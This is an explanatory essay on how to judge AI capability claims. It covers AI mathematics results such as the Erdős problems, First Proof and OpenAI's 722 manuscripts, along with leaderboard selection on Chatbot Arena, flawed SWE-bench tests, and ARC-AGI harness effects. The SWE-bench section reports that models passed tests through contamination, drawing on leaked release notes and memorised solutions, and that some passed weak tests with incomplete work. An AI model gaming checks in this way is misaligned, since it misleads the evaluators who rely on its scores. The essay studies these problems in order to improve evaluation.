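These changes in prices, budgets and opinion have no comparison group, so they are weak evidence of how much a showcase changes what people believe. Researchers can create a comparison group by choosing at random who sees a demonstration. For example, they could show a random half of the participants an agent reconciling a month's accounts, show the other half an unrelated film, and ask everyone when they expect software to do most bookkeeping. The difference between the two groups' average answers would estimate the demonstration's effect.

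The experiments by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux provide part of this evidence, but their participants predicted how the same model would answer another question rather than how fast the whole field would progress. Reading one answer on a screen is also a much weaker experience than watching a national champion lose.

Forecasts made before and after a major release are another possible source of evidence, but they are easy to misread. A forecaster should change her forecast only to the extent that the release surprises her. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do most bookkeeping by 2030. A developer is about to attempt a difficult public test, and she gives it a 60 per cent chance of passing. If it passes, she will raise her forecast to 60 per cent, and if it fails, she will lower it to 35 per cent. These numbers are consistent, because 0.6 × 60 +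 0.4 × 35 = 50.

When the developer passes, her forecast rises by only 10 points because she had already allowed for a probable success. If developers hold public tests only when they are confident of passing, a forecaster should respond even less to each success and become more doubtful when an expected demonstration doesn't take place. Someone whose forecast rises after every demonstration and never falls in between is probably overreacting.

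Other news around the time of a release can also change forecasts. A researcher could reduce this problem by asking the same people the same question shortly before and after the release, and by including a question about another technology. If forecasts for both technologies rise, the release probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

A large rise in forecasts isn't necessarily a mistake, however. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert appears to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks, though this doesn't establish that experts underestimate how soon AI will do reliable work in a bank or a hospital. Where experts do underestimate progress, a striking demonstration may move them closer to the truth, even if the developer selected it to impress them. AlphaGo's victory brought the Go professionals closer to the truth, but newspaper readers who believed the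 three-to-five-year forecast in 1954 ended up further from it. Researchers who measure how far a demonstration moves people's forecasts should therefore check later whether the new forecasts were more accurate than the old ones.

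## Mathematicians as witnesses and judges

AI developers often use research mathematics to show what their models can do. It makes a better demonstration than most, because the audience can include the leading experts on the question the model has answered, and a computer can check any proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

A valid proof is not enough to judge an AI's ability. The developer may have tried a thousand other problems, the answer may be in an old paper, or a mathematician on the staff may have supplied the main idea. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, gives a deliberately vague version of the claim that AI can do research: some AI tools will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate. Most of the public argument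 has been about which stronger versions are true.

Tao also objects to the evidence that developers offer. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise his complaints in *FrontierMath Erdős*: developers announce successes but not failures, often withhold the cost and the number of attempts, and don't publish the prompts that would show how much people helped. It may also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

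### The Berkeley meeting

On 17 and 18 May 2025, thirty prominent mathematicians met in Berkeley, California, to write a set of test questions that o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in steps before answering, couldn't solve. Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill* reports that they had difficulty doing so. The original press account, Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, reports that after two days of asking the model professor-level questions, they were stunned by what it could do.

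Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, had grown frustrated with the model's success. He gave it a question he said experts would recognise as open, "a good Ph.D.-level problem", and watched it work out a solution in about ten minutes. He said colleagues had described such models as approaching mathematical genius.

Ono was a well-qualified witness, and he had chosen the question himself, as Gates had chosen his exam. But a professor judges difficulty by how long a doctoral student would need, and the student would spend much of that time finding and reading papers. OpenAI had probably trained o4-mini on many of those papers, so the problem may have been much easier for the model than for a student. Ten minutes is also much less than a referee would take to check a new argument.

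The meeting was a poor way to measure o4-mini's success rate, because the mathematicians needed questions that it got wrong and the stories that reached the public were about its correct answers.

Live Science also made the claim stronger when it republished the article under the headline *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. Struggling to write a test that a model fails is different from being outsmarted by it, since the person who sets a question may know the answer. In 2026 the site discussed the meeting again in *'Proof by intimidation'*, which raises the possibility that AI will produce proofs even the best mathematicians struggle to understand. Experts who can't follow a proof can report only that it looks convincing.

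### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Some became central to fields, and others attracted hardly any attention. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, who had tested GPT-4 with the unicorn and now worked at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "solved" one of Erdős's problems by searching the mathematical literature and finding that someone else had already solved it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously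 unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation: "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of." Weil deleted his post. Demis Hassabis, head of rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", according to The Decoder.

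Weil's mistake is easy to understand. Bubeck's "solved" was a joke or a loose use of the word, and Sellke's "listed as open" was accurate. Anyone who combined the two without knowing how Bloom keeps his list would have written roughly what Weil did. But an executive announcing a historic result should have asked a mathematician first, and at least two of Weil's colleagues were mathematicians.

GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding ten solutions that Bloom, who probably knows these problems as well as anyone, had missed. A specialist can check a suggested reference by reading the paper, so a search tool can be worth having even if many of its suggestions are wrong. In a later post quoted by Marcus, Bubeck said this use was what had excited him. He said he wanted to show how such tools help researchers find what is already known, and wasn't claiming that AI had discovered new results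 on its own.

Bloom could correct the claim quickly because he ran the list and GPT-5 had pointed to the papers. If the model had written out ten proofs without references, mathematicians might have taken them for new work until someone happened to remember the originals.

### First Proof

A test with unpublished answers avoids this problem. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but had not published the proofs or put them online, so a model could not have looked them up or learned them in training. Because every question had a proven answer, nobody could excuse a failure by suggesting that the problem was impossible.

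The mathematicians kept their answers encrypted, gave the public a week to try the questions, and posted the solutions on 13 February. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, and its count of correct proofs changed as experts read them. PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success* reports that experts thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, and that OpenAI no longer believed another was correct.

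OpenAI's staff had also helped the model. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes a "chaotic sprint" with human prompting that broke the rules. The organisers had no way to stop this. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), their account of the next round, explains that in the first round they didn't enforce any rules about how people used the problems or grade the answers. They regarded it as an experiment that would help them design a proper benchmark.

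Without official grades, observers had to judge how well AI had done. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, told Scientific American that colleagues were "in shock". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had used AI to solve an Erdős problem, was "somewhat disappointed". These reactions were to the same ten questions, so expectations had presumably differed.

The mathematician Daniel Litt later estimated that the models had together solved "maybe eight" of the ten, but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". His estimate, in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, counts a problem as solved if any model solved it on any attempt, so it is weak evidence of what one mathematician would get from one model. The wrong answers were hard to spot. Litt described models that cited a real theorem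 but overstated it, or buried the crucial mistake in a long, tedious calculation. A user would have to look for a correct proof among these without knowing whether there was one.

For the second round, from March to June 2026, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. They recruited thirty expert referees to review 39 submissions as a journal would, with two or three referees for each. The reviews were double-blind, so referees couldn't favour or penalise a particular company's model. Referees also judged novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

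Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. This figure again counts the best result from several systems on each problem. The share of all submissions that passed could be anywhere from 18 per cent (7 of 39, if only one system passed on each of the seven problems) to 72 per cent (28 of 39, if all four did).

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that refereeing is subjective and that the organisers must repeat it for every new system. They also suspect that the problems, which have short proofs, may no longer be hard enough. However, referees have an advantage over a computer check because they can assess mathematics that is difficult to write in Lean and can distinguish a small gap from a hopeless argument.

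### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

By the time the second round ended, developers were claiming solutions to problems that no human had solved. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, counts the disproof among the results that mark a watershed in AI's ability to do mathematical research.

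It is a very strong existence proof. But OpenAI also said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", and one success from a collection of unknown size doesn't give a success rate. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. There was also a dispute about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians were unhappy with the company's academic standards.

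In September the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the 652 problems still open on his website. Bloom had criticised the use of the site to measure AI progress, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only a small change to a known technique. He therefore chose the conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult, and required that a human's solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

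Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or an internet connection, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and it solved five of the 68 at least once.

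| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs in the last column add up to $1,586. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that its model had settled five important open problems for less than $1,600. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the cost of all the attempts as more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of that money went on failed attempts, including 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures.

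Problem 1 would have made the best demonstration. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The problem dates from 1931, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

Astra solved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but Epoch scored the attempt as a failure. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch had calculated its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, every attempt had run with a bigger budget than the rules allowed. When Epoch recalculated the costs, the solution to problem 1 came to $405, which was over the limit, so Epoch removed it from the score. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra had paced its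 work using an incorrect budget display, but few presenters would have left out their most famous success for this reason.

Two solutions against none would be weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four models, but the repeated attempts make it much stronger. Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four, always for less than $300, so bad luck is unlikely to explain why the others failed on those two. The repeats also show that 3 per cent is an average of very different chances. Astra can reliably solve a few of these problems and has little or no chance on most of the rest, at least with this much money.

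The score may understate the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model with the right idea could easily use up its budget before finishing the Lean version. The list also reflects Bloom's taste. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite subject of his.

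### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 21 September OpenAI claimed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The announcement came before the proofs, and some mathematicians complained that they couldn't verify claims without them. The advisory group, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to set up, urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and avoid turning the results into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

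OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had given its model, about 4,000 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of about 9 per cent. The true rate could be lower, because some families contain only partial progress on a problem and some of the proofs may be wrong. It could also be higher, since OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and may have left out other correct solutions. The rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. If many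 were as obscure as some on Bloom's website, 9 per cent is less impressive than if they were all famous. Even so, a reader knows far more about this release than about the May and August results.

OpenAI disclosed less about how the model worked. It said that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. That average covers only published results, so it leaves out failed attempts, as the $1,586 figure did. OpenAI also said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). It published neither the prompts nor the model, so outsiders couldn't test this claim.

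OpenAI also made exceptions to its usual procedure for some of the most striking results. For example, a person edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, to make it easier to read. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who proved this result would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. He may well be right about the result's importance, but the three-hour average doesn't show how much work it took.

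On 7 October, one day after releasing the 722 papers, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expected people to find more errors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The three withdrawals are less than half a per cent of the total, but hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers in a day, so that figure is almost no guide to how many are wrong.

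About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version by mid-October, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Readers can be confident that those proofs are valid, provided the Lean statement matches the original problem, but they still need a specialist to judge whether the results are new and whether they matter. For results without a Lean version, they also need a specialist to check the proof. The advisory group hasn't endorsed the findings.

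Many mathematicians resented having to do this work. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Tao shared a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics that described the release of so many papers at once as a display of power rather than scholarship. The group asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. This makes it seriously harder to find out what the model can do, because the people best able to judge the proofs have limited time and less and less reason to give it to the company.

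Bloom's list of 68 provides a partial check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's choice of problems. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, compared with Astra's five at the start of September, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits OpenAI's release with many of the new solutions. OpenAI's models had therefore solved at most a quarter of the list, which is still a large share for problems that Bloom had picked for their difficulty only two months earlier.

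## How shared and independent tests check the claims

Like Bloom's list, the tests that American officials introduced for speech research in the 1980s used problems that the developers hadn't chosen. Years of broken promises had made the officials reluctant to pay for any such research.

### Pierce and the common task method

John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor, chaired the committee that wrote the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation. Twelve years after the Georgetown–IBM demonstration, the committee found that the translations were still not very good, and advised the government to spend money "hardheadedly" on realistic, fairly short-term goals. The linguist Mark Liberman (2015) recounts in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* that funders inferred a harsher message than the report stated and ended American support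 for machine translation.

Pierce was ruder about speech recognition in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to investors with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that "glamor" and deceit blinded the researchers as much as their funders. His most useful complaint was about method. He wrote that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment," because the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it.

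DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a speech-understanding programme in 1972 but stopped funding it after three years. According to Liberman, the government then did not fund any research on speech recognition or machine translation until 1986.

Pierce was right about the evidence but too pessimistic about the technology. According to a 2008 post on the blog Earning My Turns, the ALPAC committee expected progress to come from detailed linguistic theories and missed the statistical methods that later worked, even though these drew on communication theory, which Pierce should have found natural. He had called a machine that types whatever it hears "simply impossible" without intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. Liberman opened his 2015 talk with questions he had asked an ordinary phone in a quiet room. Although it turned "Wickham's book"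 into "Wickham zbook", the phone transcribed nearly every word correctly without anything like a native speaker's knowledge.

In 1985 Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a speech programme to meet Pierce's objections. Everyone would work on the same task with the same data, and a neutral agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would score the results. Liberman calls this the common task method.

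| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Publish the task and the evaluation plan before work starts | Choosing a task after seeing what the system does well |
| Give every team the same training and practice data | Mistaking better data for a better method |
| Publish the scoring program | Judging answers by eye, or adjusting the scoring to suit them |
| Withhold the final test data until the evaluation | Memorising the answers or tuning the system to them |
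| Have a neutral agency score the entries | Announcing only the good results |
| Make teams explain their methods when the results come out | Winning with a trick that nobody else can examine |

Some sceptics argued that you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. Researchers complained that the constant tests were like being back in first grade. But because the scoring program was public and automatic, people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Other groups joined without funding because they wanted to share the data and compare results.

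The method also revealed improvements too small for any demo audience to notice. Suppose one speech recogniser gets 20 per cent of words wrong and another gets 19 per cent wrong. Even if the mistakes were independent, a scorer would need roughly 12,000 words from each, or well over an hour of speech, for the difference to be statistically significant. Liberman says that a 1 per cent improvement was a reason to celebrate, and that progress usually came from many such improvements.

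None of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on language processing used a published dataset or a formal score, but all 274 at a comparable conference in 2010 used published data and evaluation methods. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho calls this practice the crucial but unappreciated reason for the success of predictive modelling.

Liberman directs an organisation that distributes shared language data, so he isn't a neutral judge of how much the method contributed. Computers also became far cheaper over the same period, and much more text became available in digital form. Still, the method addressed Pierce's complaint, because funders could see each year whether error rates were falling, rather than having to trust anyone's enthusiasm.

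The weakness of a shared test is that people start to select for the score. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, on the same 1,000 practice questions. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best will score about 83 per cent by luck. On a fresh test it would score about 80 per cent, provided the team can't choose its best result there too.

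### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena has ranked language models by public vote since 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated system's answer about 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 11 points means about 52 per cent.

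Developers can't choose the tasks or the judges, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some entered many unnamed versions of a model, saw how voters rated them and published only one. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

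A company gains more when its versions' scores vary more widely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 27 about 2 and the best of 50 about 2.25. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for 10 versions in their list of findings and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. The first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

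LMArena disputed both the figures and the charge of favouritism. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes that would shrink to zero as new people voted. It also said that any developer could test versions privately, and that it had published its policy in March 2024.

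LMArena's figure of 11 points appears to include only chance variation in the votes. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, chance gives a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14, which is close to LMArena's figure. Fresh votes remove that kind of gain, but not a real difference between versions, such as a style voters like.

Singh and colleagues tested both effects on the site. They entered two identical copies of an image model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena is right that a gap this size is ordinary noise, but a company that is allowed to publish either score will choose the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

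LMArena thinks it is good that its site helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the score is meant to help users pick a chatbot. The score is a poorer guide to which company builds better models, because one company may have entered 27 versions and another only one. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply, a post on social media, didn't address this. LMArena has since said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release.

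Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on LMArena's leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that their model appeared in few votes. They found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In their experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a related test. LMArena objected that this test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters, but it gives companies a reason to want the data.

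### Faults in the tests themselves

Even when nobody selects among entries, the test may be faulty. SWE-bench, one of the best-known tests of AI programmers, takes real problems from open-source software projects. A model is given a description of a bug or a missing feature and has to change the code. It passes if its change satisfies automatic tests that are hidden from it.

In 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI then looked again at 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts at each. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 per cent of them were faulty.

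In one case, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the description, so an otherwise correct solution that used a different name failed. In another, the description covered one of three bugs, but the tests checked all three.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If these were impossible and the others were all sound, an honest programmer could score at most about 84 per cent. The models were already scoring close to that, so the benchmark would have shown almost no further progress.

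Models could get past this limit only with information they shouldn't have had. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. Faulty tests had lowered the scores and contamination had raised them, both by unknown amounts.

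OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was unusable.

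The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones too. Some of those passes were probably undeserved, because in 9.4 per cent of the tasks the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were so weak they could let an incomplete solution through.

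OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people judge them. But it published examples that any programmer can check, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels the test "Flawed". The audits also give reason to distrust a small lead on any benchmark that nobody has examined this closely.

### The model shown and the model sold

A sound test can still mislead buyers if the developer submits a different model from the one it later sells. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3 and announced its scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7 per cent within the foundation's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent earlier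 that year.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41 per cent with reasoning time set to low and 53 per cent at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview, and that it was tuned for use in OpenAI's products and could read images. OpenAI had trained the preview partly on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but didn't train the released version on them directly. Buyers couldn't get as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the preview.

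The preview's scores were good evidence that an AI system could solve most of these puzzles, which many people had doubted, but a poor guide to what customers would get four months later. A developer can avoid this confusion by naming the exact version it tested and having someone test the released version too, as ARC Prize did here.

A result from the same test shows why evaluators should count every attempt. At its high setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82 per cent of those right, but only about 30 per cent of the full set. ARC Prize found that the unanswered puzzles tended to be harder, and left the result off its leaderboard.

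### Who pays the testers

OpenAI's December announcement also included a score of about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch made the funding public only when OpenAI announced o3, and some mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. In January 2025 Epoch admitted it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set OpenAI hadn't seen.

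Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company that can see the problems can learn which methods work on them, even without training on them. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April, it scored about 10 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had reported in December. Epoch used a somewhat different set of problems, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. If readers had known about the funding in December, they could have treated the 25 per cent as the developer's own claim and waited for Epoch's result.

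ARC Prize isn't fully independent of OpenAI. It appeared at the launch event for the o3 preview, tested the model at two levels of computing power that OpenAI had chosen, and later thanked the company for credits that paid for more tests. It reported that in those later tests, neither o3 nor o4-mini scored above 3 per cent on its newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. A tester that accepts a company's help and still publishes poor results for its models is more credible than one that has published only good results.

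Anthropic didn't give the AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, but even testers who get early access have to run most commercial models on the developer's own computers. ARC Prize keeps its "semi-private" puzzles off the internet, but it has to send them to OpenAI's servers to test an OpenAI model. It can ask OpenAI to promise not to keep them, but writing new puzzles is the surest protection.

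"Independently tested" covers quite different arrangements, so readers need to know who paid for the test, whether the developer had seen the questions, who chose the settings and whether the tester could have published a bad result.

### When a test understates a system

An independent tester can still set up a model badly. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer moves.

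This looked odd given how the model had played other games. In a public livestream, it had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only pictures of the screen. The business professor Ethan Mollick had shown it beating a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. Both results could have been accurate, because a livestream gives a model plenty of time to recover from mistakes, while ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra moves. But the contrast was a good reason to check the test.

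OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, as it does in ChatGPT. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

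OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score about 48 per cent. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, but this presumably combines the results of many players, so comparing 100 per cent with a single model's score would be a mistake.

OpenAI wanted a higher score and ran this test itself, on games that anyone could practise. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The 7.8 per cent score was correct under ARC Prize's conditions, but it was not the limit of what the model could do.

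### One model, two harnesses

By September ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses, and it published both sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI launched the model. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning and summarised long sessions, using features that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs at six levels of reasoning effort.

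| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

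The 99.9 per cent is the best of six results, but reporting the best one makes little difference here because the worst is 96.7 per cent. The harness matters far more, since Astra did better in OpenAI's harness with no extra reasoning than in the Standard one with maximum reasoning, and at lower cost.

The 62.7 per cent figure is the one to use when comparing Astra with another company's model, because both models are tested under the same conditions. It measures how well the model plays when it must decide for itself what to write down. The 99.9 per cent figure measures what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. A bank or government assessing what an attacker could do with a model should also prefer the second kind of figure, because attackers will use whatever setup works best.

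Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Of the 92-point gap, 55 points come from replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness, and 37 come from changing Astra's harness. Astra is a much better player than Sol even when both use the Standard harness, but the reports credited the model with all of the improvement.

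ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels when run in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who finished it, which is harder to beat than the performance of a typical player because it excludes everyone who gave up. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt cites the 96 per cent figure on OpenAI's launch page without naming the harness.

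ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks.

### Turning a showing into a test

A buyer can take most of these precautions without a laboratory. Suppose the start-up comes back to the accountant with a new version of its agent. She watches it reconcile three months of books in nine minutes without a mistake. She is impressed and asks to test it. Her firm closed 720 months of clients' books last year, and none of them has been online.

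She first draws 80 of those months at random. Before the agent sees any of them, she and the founders write down that a success means matching every payment and correctly explaining every difference within 30 minutes. They agree that one fixed version of the agent will get one attempt at each month. If the founders want to enter three versions, she will report the results of all three. She gives the founders 20 other months to practise on and lets them use their own harness so that she doesn't underrate the agent.

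The agent finishes 74 of the 80 months. It crashes or runs out of time on the other six, and she counts these as failures. A log records each time an employee of the start-up corrects the agent or gives it a hint. She then mixes the finished work with reconciliations by human bookkeepers, all in the same format, so that the two colleagues who mark them don't know which is which.

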